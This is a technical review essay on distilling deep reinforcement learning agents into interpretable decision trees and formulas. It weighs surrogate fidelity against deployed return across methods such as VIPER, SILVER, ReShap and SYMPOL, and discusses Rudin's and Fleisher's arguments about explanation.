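A U-tree can help show what return the network predicts for each action and which features drive that prediction, but not whether the prediction is correct. An engineer with both a U-tree and a TripleTree could find where the network is overconfident by looking for states in which its estimate is much higher than the return the agent usually gets.

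*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses a network's Q estimates to decide where a surrogate needs more detail. The method starts with one linear formula that predicts the agent's action in every state. It then finds states where the formula's action has a low estimated value, groups them into clusters, and gives each cluster its own formula. For a new state, the surrogate uses the formula of the nearest cluster centre. On several standard tasks, the surrogate came close to the original agent's performance with a reasonably small set of formulas.

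This adds detail where mistakes seem harmful, but the method ranks states only by the value of the formula's action. That value is also low when a car is about to crash whatever it does, so the method may add detail where the formula isn't causing the problem. Subtracting the value of the formula's action from the value of the agent's action would avoid this. A surrogate with extra detail only where actions affect return may also misrepresent the agent's harmless habits, which matters more to someone studying the agent than to someone replacing it.

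### How behaviour changes during training

A finished agent's behaviour doesn't show how the agent learned it. *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2022) uses trees to show when and where an agent's behaviour changes as it learns. This work is part of Bewley's 2024 thesis, which covers TripleTree and then models of learning.

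The data are pairs of successive states, each labelled with the training episode it came from. A tree divides the states into regions, and the algorithm counts how often the agent moves from each region to each other one. It chooses the boundaries that make the stages of training easiest to tell apart, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(Σ ρᵢJᵢ) − Σ ρᵢH(Jᵢ)

Jᵢ is the share of each kind of move at stage i, ρᵢ is the weight of that stage, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the moves are. For two stages with equal weight, the divergence is 0 if the agent makes each kind of move equally often in both, and 1 bit if the stages have no moves in common, so that a single move identifies the stage. The algorithm deducts a penalty for each additional region to keep the tree small. It then divides the training period into time windows in the same way.

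The researchers tested this on an agent that learned to cross a maze with two internal walls over 750 episodes. The tree had 12 regions, and its first and third splits fell exactly on the walls, although the algorithm wasn't given their locations. The algorithm also divided the training into 10 windows, whose boundaries lined up with jumps and turns in the agent's reward. In the sixth window, the agent often got stuck below the upper wall, but this happened less in later windows.

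The lander agent took random actions for 250 episodes, then learned for another 250. The method placed all the boundaries between windows in the learning phase, as it should if it detects real change. Across the six windows, the craft first tips over to the left, then drifts left more slowly, briefly stops approaching from that side, and finally lands from there in an arc. For each window, the method can also pick out the most typical episode for a person to watch.

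Because the method looks for contrasts, anything that stays the same, such as a fault present from the first episode to the last, produces no split. The tree also leaves out actions and rewards, so it can show that the agent stopped getting stuck but not what the agent learned that fixed the problem. The thesis lists thorough user evaluations and more scalable tree-growing algorithms as future work.

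### Finding the objects that matter on a screen

Many agents receive an image rather than a list of positions and speeds, and a tree that splits on single pixels is hard to read. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, solved this for simple video games. Their program treats the most common colour as the background, groups adjacent pixels of the same colour into objects, and records each object's position and velocity. The researchers then fitted a decision tree to the actions of a trained neural network in 13 games, so that a rule could refer to the ball or the paddle.

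Fidelity was high in most games, between 74% and 99%. But the agents tended to play each game in a similar way every time, which made their actions easier to predict. When the researchers had the game repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, fidelity fell in 12 of the 13 games. In Seaquest, it fell from 93% to 66%.

A tree can predict the right action from the wrong objects, so Sieusahai and Guzdial added a test:

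1. They ranked the objects in a game state by their contribution to the surrogate's prediction and took the top 10%.
2. They replaced the features of these objects with values from other recorded states, which gave 800 altered versions.
3. They kept the version that most weakened the surrogate's original prediction.
4. They showed this version to the agent and checked whether its action changed.

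The agent changed its action in 72% of cases on average, with large differences between games:

| Game | Fidelity | Fidelity with randomly repeated actions | Agent changed its action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman | 98.0% | 88.7% | 94.6% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Seaquest | 93.2% | 66.2% | 76.8% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 77.6% | 86.0% |

Sieusahai and Guzdial conclude that the surrogate and the agent largely rely on the same features, even in games where the surrogate predicts actions poorly. Their test improves on measuring fidelity alone because it changes what the agent sees. However, it lacks a control, since they do not report how often the agent changed its action when they altered objects that the surrogate ranked as unimportant. An agent that reacts to any disturbance would also score highly, which could explain the result for Boxing. The altered screens may also show scenes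 that never occur in the game. The test also used a group of 100 trees rather than the single tree that a person would read.

In Asterix the surrogate predicted the agent's actions well, yet changing the objects most important to the surrogate usually made no difference to the agent. An engineer who relied on fidelity would have trusted the explanation for Asterix more than the one for Boxing. The surrogate can suggest which objects matter to the agent, but it can't establish that the agent uses them as the tree does. The researchers ran no study with human readers, and they warn that inaccurate explanations could still increase people's trust.

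### Explanations written from a path through the tree

Even a readable path through a decision tree is a list of conditions, and many people would prefer a sentence about what the agent is trying to do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write that sentence. They first fit a decision tree to the agent. For the state in question, they extract the path from root to leaf, turn it into text and give it to the language model, along with a description of the task, some examples and the agent's action.

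Their main test is a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Suppose the engineer moves east, towards both an unexplored room and some rubble. If the decision path checks only for unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring. The researchers wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew each agent's real strategy and could mark the explanations right or wrong.

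In ambiguous states like this one, the language model GPT-4 identified the exploring strategy of an engineer or medic in 18 of 20 cases when given the tree path. When given samples of the agent's behaviour instead, or neither, it was right in none, because it described the agents as rescuers by default. It also invented far fewer facts when given the path. Each condition had only 20 cases, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

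The path was less helpful in other respects. When exploring agents were heading for a distant target, GPT-4 identified the specific target in only 25% of cases. When a rescuing agent was about to complete its current goal, the explanation led to a correct prediction of the next action only 40% of the time, because the path contains little about what comes afterwards. Testing on hand-written policies may also make the method look better than it is, since a tree can easily recover a policy that explicitly checks whether rooms are unexplored, and a neural network may contain no such check.

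Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the method's explanations as with none, and did not differ significantly from the odds with explanations written by a human expert. A plain text version of the same path was much less useful, so the language model's inference about the agent's aim seems to have helped.

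But the participants were poor judges of explanations. They could not reliably spot invented facts, and they liked explanations based on samples of behaviour about as much as those based on the tree, although the ones based on samples helped them far less. Some knew that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy and still rated it equally good or better. The method can suggest what an agent is probably trying to do, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee that this is how the agent decides. Errors can enter when the tree imitates the agent and when the language model interprets the tree.

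People's preferences are a poor test of newer systems. *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that takes part in group conversations, with its choices explained by paths from surrogate trees. One version of its network chooses in stages, deciding for example whether to address one person or everyone and whether to start a topic or respond. Another makes the whole choice at once. In an online study, 20 people found explanations from the staged version more helpful and preferred them. This suggests that designers can make an agent easier to explain by giving it intermediate choices that people recognise, but it doesn't show that the explanations were more accurate.

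*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) proposes a way to test these explainers' accuracy without relying on people's impressions. Model checking computes a system's properties from a formal description of it. Here it determines whether an action is safe or optimal, so testers can compare a language model's answers with the correct ones. The test requires a formal model of the environment and checks only the facts that an explanation draws on. It could catch a language model that wrongly describes braking as the safest action, but not one that correctly describes braking as safest and wrongly gives that as the agent's reason.

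## The case for deploying the interpretable model

Every surrogate described so far can misrepresent the agent it imitates. Deploying the interpretable model avoids this problem, because a decision tree that drives the car is itself the agent. Justifying deployment also requires evidence that such a model can do the black-box agent's job.

### Rudin's argument

The best-known version of the case comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin is concerned with decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, where organisations use black boxes and sometimes add a surrogate to explain them. The core of the argument is a dilemma:

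- If the surrogate matched the black box perfectly, it would be equivalent to the black box, and nobody would need the black box.
- If the match is imperfect, the surrogate is wrong about the black box somewhere. With 90% agreement, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect. Users who can't tell which tenth can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the black box either.

The claim about a perfect match is correct for a readable tree that gives the agent's action in every state. An engineer could install this tree, and the car would drive exactly as before, with the same faults. But a perfect surrogate can't always replace the agent. A local surrogate can't drive the car outside the few states it covers, and one that predicts only the agent's return can't drive it at all. A regulator may have no power to install a perfect copy. And when researchers convert a network exactly into a tree,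 the tree can be too large to read.

The claim about an imperfect match is true by definition, but how much it matters depends on who uses the surrogate. An engineer with access to both models can run them on the car's past decisions and see which ones the tree gets wrong. At 90% fidelity, the engineer lacks an explanation for a tenth of the decisions but knows which they are. Predictions about new situations are riskier. If the tree brakes for cyclists at dusk and nobody has tested the agent there, the engineer can't tell whether the agent would brake too. A defendant who receives an explanation of a bail decision usually can't run the black box, so Rudin's conclusion fits that case much better. Rudin also points out that a surrogate can give the same outputs as a black box while relying on different features, which comparing outputs wouldn't reveal.

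The last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box, doesn't follow. If an engineer discards a bad surrogate, the agent's record in road tests doesn't change.

The tree and the network still disagree in some states after the tree is installed. Such a disagreement is an error in the explanation while the network drives, but once the tree drives, it changes how the car behaves and may cause a crash. Rudin's argument therefore also needs the premise that interpretable models can perform about as well as black boxes.

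### Rudin's evidence on accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that people must always trade accuracy for interpretability. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. People are also less likely to make mistakes when using the short list. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries on a 130-item form, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

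COMPAS is a slightly awkward example, because only secrecy makes it a black box. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts don't need a secret formula, but it doesn't test whether a simple model can match a complex one. Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is better evidence. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find problems in the data and false assumptions about it, and their most accurate final models were simple.

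Rudin makes this claim mainly about structured data with meaningful features, and acknowledges that interpretable models often take more expertise and computing time to build. Rudin also allows that some high-stakes task might need a black box, but had not found one in years of work on health care, criminal justice and energy.

Rudin also suggests a legal rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Either rule would still allow a black box that clearly performs better.

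### Fleisher's defence of imperfect explanations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, draws on the philosophy of science to reply to this argument. Fleisher accepts that a perfectly faithful, readable model would make the black box unnecessary, but argues that a less faithful one can still provide understanding. Critics say that a surrogate can offer only a rationalisation because it computes something different from the black box and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher points out that many successful scientific models differ from what they model in the same ways.

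The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats a gas as molecules that never interact. No such gas exists, yet a student who learns the law gains some real understanding of why heating a sealed can raises the pressure. The false assumption even helps, by keeping the law simple and indicating that the interactions hardly matter. Other false assumptions remove influences that do matter but would hide the pattern of interest. For example, biologists explain why vampire bats share food using a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which makes the long-term benefit of sharing easier to see.

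Fleisher argues that surrogates can help in the same ways. The main example is LIME, a method that fits a weighted sum to a black box's outputs near one input. In one case, LIME showed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The weighted sum does not accurately describe what the classifier computes, but it helped people find this fault.

This shows that a surrogate can be useful without being fully faithful, but not that any particular surrogate is useful. Fleisher concedes that successful uses may be rare so far, partly because different methods often disagree about the same decision. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a way to tell good simplifications from deceptive ones. The gas law passes because physicists can add the interactions between molecules back in and confirm that they make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature.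 A pollution model from the Dutch health institute failed because, to save computing time, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km while nitrogen from farms could travel much further, and so it overstated farms' share of the pollution. Sullivan finds that leading explanation methods often fail too.

A decision tree that models a driving agent can reasonably leave out light levels if light makes no difference to the agent, but the omission is dangerous if the agent misses cyclists at dusk. Finding out which is true requires experiments on the agent.

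Fleisher's comparison of networks to gases also overlooks that an engineer may be able to replace the network with something simpler, whereas a physicist can't replace a real gas with an ideal one. If a readable policy performs as well as the network, there is little reason to settle for a simplified account of the network. Rudin's examples are all predictive systems, so they don't show whether such policies exist for agents.

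### DAgger and the cost of a mistake

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known algorithm for building an interpretable policy to deploy. The researchers wanted policies whose safety they could prove mathematically, which is very slow or infeasible for most neural networks. Decision trees are much easier to check but hard to train, so VIPER trains a tree to imitate a neural network that has already been trained.

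A tree in control must cope with the states it gets itself into. VIPER therefore builds on DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues designed as a remedy for covariate shift. For the driving agent, it would work like this:

1. The network drives, and the engineer records each state and the network's action.
2. The engineer fits a tree to the records.
3. The tree drives. It brakes late and ends up too close to a lorry, a state the network never got into.
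4. For every state the tree reached, the engineer queries the network for the action it would have taken and adds this to the records.
5. The engineer fits a new tree to all the records and returns to step 3. After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the best tree.

Ross and colleagues proved limits on how badly an imitator can do with and without this loop. Let J be a policy's expected total cost over T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let ε be the imitator's rate of disagreement with its teacher. Then:

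Plain imitation: J(imitator) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

DAgger: J(imitator) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a constant

For plain imitation, ε is the rate in states the teacher visits. For DAgger, it is the rate in states the successive imitators visit, where a small tree may match the teacher less often. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. In the earlier example, with 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, plain imitation can add a cost of up to 10. If the teacher can recover from any mistake at a cost of 2, DAgger's limit is 0.2 plus the constant. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's limit is no better than plain imitation's.

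### How VIPER weights states

Driving involves mistakes of this kind, and VIPER's main addition to DAgger is to concentrate the tree on the states where they can happen. It gives each recorded state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the return the teacher would collect from state s, and minₐ Q(s, a) is the return if it took the worst available action first. Suppose the best and worst actions lead to returns of 10 and 9.5 on an empty road, and 7 and −43 just before an occupied junction. The weights are the differences, 0.5 and 50. VIPER therefore draws the junction state 100 times as often when it samples examples for the next tree, so a tree with few leaves will use them on junctions. Because the weight depends on the worst action even if no tree would ever choose it, VIPER may also use up leaves on states where only an absurd action is dangerous.

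Bastani and colleagues use an invented corridor to show why plain agreement with the teacher is the wrong target. The teacher walks left and, just before the end, turns off to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher in every state along the way except the turning, and collects nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but reaches a nearly equal reward at the other end. The first policy therefore ranks higher on fidelity, although the second ranks higher when each disagreement is weighted by how much return it loses.

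They also prove a bound for the weighted version of DAgger that doesn't include u as a separate factor. Each disagreement counts in proportion to its weight, so errors in harmless states add very little. However, the proof requires convexity, which tree-fitting lacks, so the bound motivates VIPER but doesn't guarantee its results. VIPER fits a new tree in every round and uses cross-validation to keep the one with the highest return. It can therefore choose an earlier tree that plays better over a later one that copies the network closely.

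### Pong, cart-pole and what the proofs cover

In the video game Pong, the teacher network scored the maximum of 21 in every test game, and so did a VIPER tree with 769 nodes. Trees from plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to match this. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. The network worked from screen images, whereas the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which the researchers had extracted from the images. In a version of cart-pole where the cart must move right while keeping the pole up, a tree with one question and two leaves achieved the full score of 200.

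Bastani and colleagues then used automated tools to prove properties of their trees:

| Task | What they proved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | How far each of five game states can change before the tree's action changes | Doesn't show that the tree wins |
| Toy Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent | The tree never loses | Only after a repair; the ball must keep a minimum vertical speed |
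| Cart-pole, moving right | The pole stays up | First ten steps only; simplified physics |
| Cart-pole, balancing | The pole returns to balance after a small disturbance | Approximate physics; only close to the balanced position |

The toy Pong result is the best argument for replacing the black-box agent. A tree with 31 nodes kept the ball in play for the full 250 steps in all 50 test games, but the proof tool found a fault those games had not revealed. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss. The researchers examined the tree, found the poor action responsible and prevented it by adding one question at the top, without retraining. The tool then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

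Checking was also fast. For Atari Pong, each state took under three seconds. When the researchers applied an existing tool to a neural network with the same inputs, four of the states took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and the check on the fifth had not finished after an hour.

But nobody could follow a 769-node policy as a whole. Bastani and colleagues present their goal as verification and contrast it with earlier work on interpretability. A computer can prove properties of a decision tree that is far too large for a person to read, so a policy can be verifiable without being interpretable.

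### Whether the tree or the network was to be deployed

Bewley criticises the VIPER paper for confusing the two uses of an interpretable model. Bewley takes Bastani and colleagues to mean that their proofs about the tree also hold for "the black box itself". This would be a serious error, because the tree and the network can act differently, and VIPER trains the tree on states that the network may never visit.

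The paper doesn't support this reading. Bastani and colleagues say that their goal is to learn policies they can verify, and they describe the tree throughout as the policy or controller. When they found the fault in toy Pong, they repaired the tree. In a footnote, they add that the original network didn't have this fault, but that they have no way of knowing whether it has others, so they did not take the proof to cover the network. The balancing result is even clearer evidence, because the tree in that proof did not imitate a black-box agent. Neither the network nor the tree that imitated it was stable, so they trained another tree to imitate a standard control method that isn't a neural network.

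The tree was therefore the model to deploy, and Bewley's charge is mistaken, but the warning behind it is sound. In toy Pong only the tree had the fault, but in another case a fault could just as easily be only in the network. An engineer who proved the tree safe and then installed the network in a car would have no proof that the car was safe.

Like Bewley, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) read VIPER this way. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, they list it among methods that focus on "explaining an existing agent". The VIPER paper's own phrase, "policy extraction", may have encouraged this reading, since it suggests that the tree was already inside the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the distinction more clearly, separating trees that are themselves the agent's policy from surrogates for an opaque one.

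### Fidelity as a means to return

Someone building a replacement uses the network as a source of good examples. Copying it is worthwhile as long as this raises the tree's return, and Bewley says such a builder should be "passionately disinterested" in fidelity for its own sake. In his driving experiments, the largest trees predicted more than 99.9% of actions correctly on unseen data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

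Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured fidelity and return separately on Mountain Car. They fitted trees of depth two to nine to a network's actions. Deeper trees agreed with the network more often, and those of depth seven or more matched or slightly beat its average return of −154. But when they compared returns start by start across the whole range of positions and speeds, the gap between tree and network didn't shrink as the trees got deeper, and if anything grew slightly. A builder would be content with any of the deeper trees, since they get the car up the hill.

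Imitation has a more basic problem when the tree must be small. Suppose the best driving policy needs 500 rules, and a different policy with eight rules is almost as good. An eight-leaf tree trained to copy the 500-rule policy will probably copy it badly, and may never find the good eight-rule one. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues call this the "imitation gap" in *SPOT* (2025). In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Vos and Verwer argue that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, don't achieve the best return possible for their size.

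### Training trees directly for return

The alternative is to drop the teacher and train the tree directly on reward. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change to each of the network's numbers would affect the result, then shifts them all slightly in the direction that improves it. This doesn't work on an ordinary tree, because moving a threshold from 10 metres to 10.01 usually changes no actions and so doesn't show which direction would improve the result.

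*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) gets around this problem with a method called SYMPOL. Every question in the tree has a strict yes or no answer when the tree chooses an action, but the training algorithm treats the answers as if they changed smoothly when it works out how to adjust the tree. A neural network estimates returns during training, but the policy itself is always an ordinary tree. Earlier methods trained a network or a "soft" tree, whose questions blend several features, and converted it at the end, which Marton and colleagues show can lose much of the performance. SYMPOL has no conversion step, so people read and deploy the same policy that earned the reward in training.

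Training a tree is less stable than training a network, because a change to the top question can redirect every state. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on. Its trees average about 50 nodes. Marton and colleagues report that these trees perform about as well as unrestricted models in most test environments, and better in those where the features are categories instead of measurements. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) presents SYMPOL as part of a wider family of methods and shows that it works with two standard learning algorithms.

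Another approach searches for the best possible tree of a given size. Vos and Verwer's OMDT describes the whole decision process and the tree as one large optimisation problem and gives it to a general-purpose solver. According to Xiong and colleagues, OMDT is feasible for roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states, but on tic-tac-toe it took hours to overtake VIPER. Their own method, SPOT, alternates between two steps. It calculates how good each state is under the current tree, then searches for the tree that chooses the best actions given those values.

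They compared the methods on nine problems with 256 to 7,958 states, allowing an hour for each and limiting the trees to eight leaves. They tried SPOT on its own and also starting from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. Four of the problems show how mixed the results were (higher returns are better):

| Problem | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT starting from OMDT's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
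| Tiger chasing an antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
| Shared network channel | 1,038 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 |
| FireWire connection | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
| Wireless network | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

Xiong and colleagues highlight gains of 1,202% on the FireWire problem and 506% on the shared channel. The FireWire gain is large, but the shared-channel scores are close to zero both before and after the gain. SPOT with a head start did worse than OMDT on three of the nine problems, including the tiger, although Xiong and colleagues say it consistently does better. The method also doesn't guarantee the best tree overall. It is certain to converge on an optimal policy only if a tree of the permitted size can express one, and the researchers stopped each search in these tests after five minutes.

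Both methods also need a complete list of states and the probability of every transition. Three measurements with 20 levels each make 8,000 states, about as many as in the largest problem in the comparison, and a car has far more than three measurements.

Where engineers can solve the full problem first, imitation may still be the easier route. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) deals with a company that serves language models and must decide when to give users lower-quality answers because demand is high. The optimal policy is a large chart that engineers would find hard to implement, so the researchers fit a tree to it. They penalise the tree for the extra cost of each wrong choice, weighted by how often the situation occurs:

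Σ μ(s) × [Q(s, tree's action) − Q(s, best action)]

Here Q is a cost, so lower is better, and μ(s) is how often the optimal policy visits state s. Unlike VIPER's weight, this formula depends on the action the tree chooses. But μ comes from the optimal policy, so the formula doesn't account for covariate shift. The researchers check for such problems by running simulations with the tree in control. Each leaf becomes a line an engineer can enter in a configuration, such as one that sets which class of request to downgrade during a surge.

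### What replacement costs

A tree can come close to a network's return on many tasks, but the size it needs to do so varies greatly. These results all come from trees that imitate a network:

| Task | Source | Tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | Bastani and colleagues | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 31 nodes | 250 | 250 |
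| Mountain Car | Dahlin and colleagues | Depth 7 or more | About −154 or slightly better | −154 |
| Atari Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 127 nodes | 20 | 21 |
| Atari Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Trees match networks on simple tasks with a few meaningful measurements, which fits Rudin's claim about structured data. In Atari Pong, the tree needs six times as many nodes to gain the last point. On the half-cheetah, the tree needed thousands of nodes and still fell about 4% short of the network. Some of the extra size and the shortfall may come from imitation rather than from trees themselves, and direct training might produce a smaller tree that does as well. SYMPOL's small trees make this plausible, but the exact methods can't help here because they require a list of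 states. All the tasks are simulations, and the Atari Pong image had to be converted into a few readable numbers before a tree could use it.

Rudin's proposed rule would clearly require the three-node tree for cart-pole. The half-cheetah is a harder case because its tree comes close to the network's return but, with 9,757 nodes, is hardly interpretable. A regulator applying the rule would first have to decide how large a tree can be and still count as interpretable.

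## The case for one model that does both

An engineer who has trained a small tree from a network may want to use the tree as both a description of the network and a possible replacement for it. If one tree could do both, the engineer would fit it once, read it to learn how the network behaves, and install it if it performed well enough. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* lists proving safety, predicting an agent's behaviour, and inspecting which features matter among the uses for tree policies.

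None of these uses is a problem if the tree is the agent. The disputed claim is that the same tree can both replace a network and describe it. One argument for this is that a model that plays badly has probably missed whatever makes the network play well. Another is that we can check how well a tree plays by running it, while a description that never acts is harder to test. Recent methods, exact conversion, and safeguards each test the claim in a different way.

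### Turning explanations into a policy

In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) argue that explaining individual decisions is not enough in high-stakes settings, because users still can't reproduce or predict the agent's behaviour. Their method, later named SILVER, builds a policy from these explanations.

The explanations are Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. This is the technique whose two versions Chen and colleagues compared in 2020. For feature i out of n, the value is:

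φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of the other features, and v(C) is the network's average output when only the features in C are known. Suppose a driving network outputs −1 for braking and +1 for accelerating, and its average output is 0.2. Knowing only the gap to the next vehicle lowers the average to −0.4, knowing only the speed lowers it to −0.2, and knowing both lowers it to −1. Adding the gap therefore lowers the output by 0.6 when the speed is unknown and by 0.8 when it is known, so the gap's Shapley value is the average, −0.7. The Shapley value for speed is −0.5, and the two values add up to −1.2, the full change from 0.2 to −1.

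SILVER then works as follows:

1. It runs the trained network, records the states and calculates a list of Shapley values for each.
2. It sorts these lists into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. It finds the points that lie about equally far from two cluster centres, where the network should be close to switching actions.
4. It looks up the original states for these points and fits a linear formula to them.

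For a network trained to balance a pole on a cart, the result was:

f = −0.193x − 0.523ẋ − θ − θ̇ + 0.0014

Here x and ẋ are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and θ̇ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The cart moves left if f is positive and right otherwise, so it mostly moves in the direction the pole is falling. Li and colleagues derived such rules from networks trained with the standard algorithms DQN, PPO and A2C. All three rules scored the maximum of 500 over ten test runs.

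On Mountain Car, the rules derived from PPO and A2C beat their networks, and the one from DQN did slightly worse than its network. All three gave steadier results than the networks. But the PPO rule can't be right as printed. It pushes the car left only if 0.35x − ẋ − 0.3 is positive. In the standard task, the position x never exceeds 0.6 and the velocity ẋ never falls below −0.07, so this quantity is at most −0.02 and the car always pushes right. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill that way. The printed A2C rule has the same problem. Unless Li and colleagues rescaled the measurements first, the printed formulas are not the policies they tested.

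The paper reports returns but not fidelity, so it supports using the rules as policies but gives little evidence about whether they describe the networks. SILVER's choice of Shapley values adds to this doubt because it uses the version that accounts for correlations between features, which can credit a feature the network ignores if it is correlated with one the network uses. Chen and colleagues classed this version as true to the data rather than true to the model.

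### The same method on Atari games

SILVER assumes that each cluster of Shapley values corresponds to one action. This is plausible with two actions but fails with many, because a state can lie close to several clusters at once. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026; first released in October 2025) addresses this by checking which action the network would take at each boundary point. The paper applies the method to two Atari games, Ms Pacman and Road Runner, using a neural network to compress each screen into 16 numbers.

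The method uses one boundary point for every pair of actions. Ms Pacman has nine actions, which gives 36 points, and Road Runner has 18, which gives 153. Although the researchers recorded 1,000 games per network, they fitted each surrogate to only these few points. They tried decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression as surrogates. Logistic regression calculates a separate weighted sum for each action and chooses the action with the highest sum.

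A model's fidelity to the network was not a reliable guide to how well it played. In Ms Pacman, a logistic regression agreed with the PPO network in 82.9% of states but played badly. In Road Runner, a tree agreed with the DQN network in only 54.7% of states but played better than the network. Qian and Zhao conclude that fidelity measures agreement with the network, not skill at the game. Zhou and Bewley had made similar arguments.

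The Road Runner tree would be a reasonable replacement for its network, but as a description of the network, it gives the wrong action in almost half of all states. Some of these errors may be harmless, since different button combinations can have the same effect in an Atari game. But neither the fidelity score nor the tree's good play shows which errors are harmless.

### How ReShap works

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, changed the method again. ReShap has three steps:

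1. The trained network plays 1,000 games. The program records every state and the network's action in it. For Atari games, it again reduces each screen to 16 numbers.
2. It calculates Shapley values to show how much each number contributes to the network's choices.
3. It fits a tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to all the recorded states and actions.

The Shapley values no longer affect which states the surrogate learns from. ReShap is therefore ordinary imitation learning with a separate ranking of the features. The surrogate also learns only from states the network visits, without DAgger's corrections, so covariate shift remains a danger.

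The researchers added the lunar lander task, whose eight measurements have physical meanings. This table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its network's:

| Task and network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman, DQN | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms Pacman, PPO | About 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
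| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | About 0% |
| Lunar lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

Linear regression fails because it treats the numbers that label the actions as quantities. In the lander task, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the formula's output falls halfway between left and right, it rounds to 2 and the main engine fires, which may be the worst choice. These small errors add up until the craft crashes.

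The table omits the Atari networks trained with A2C because each took the same action in every recorded state. In Ms Pacman, that was action 8 in all 173,506 states. The fitted tree is a single leaf that matches the network perfectly, so Qian and colleagues disregard its fidelity and return. The tree is worthless as a replacement for the network, but it is an excellent diagnosis because an engineer can see at a glance that the network's play doesn't respond to the game.

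In the lander results for DQN, by contrast, the surrogate that matched the network more often earned the lower return. The tree matched the network in 78.0% of states but earned less than half its return, while the logistic regression matched it in 73.0% and earned about twice its return. The logistic regression is therefore the better replacement, but there is a slight reason to prefer the tree as a description, even though it is wrong in more than a fifth of states. Qian and colleagues present their surrogates as both replacements and explanations, but they treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one, which is sensible for a replacement but wrong for an explanation.

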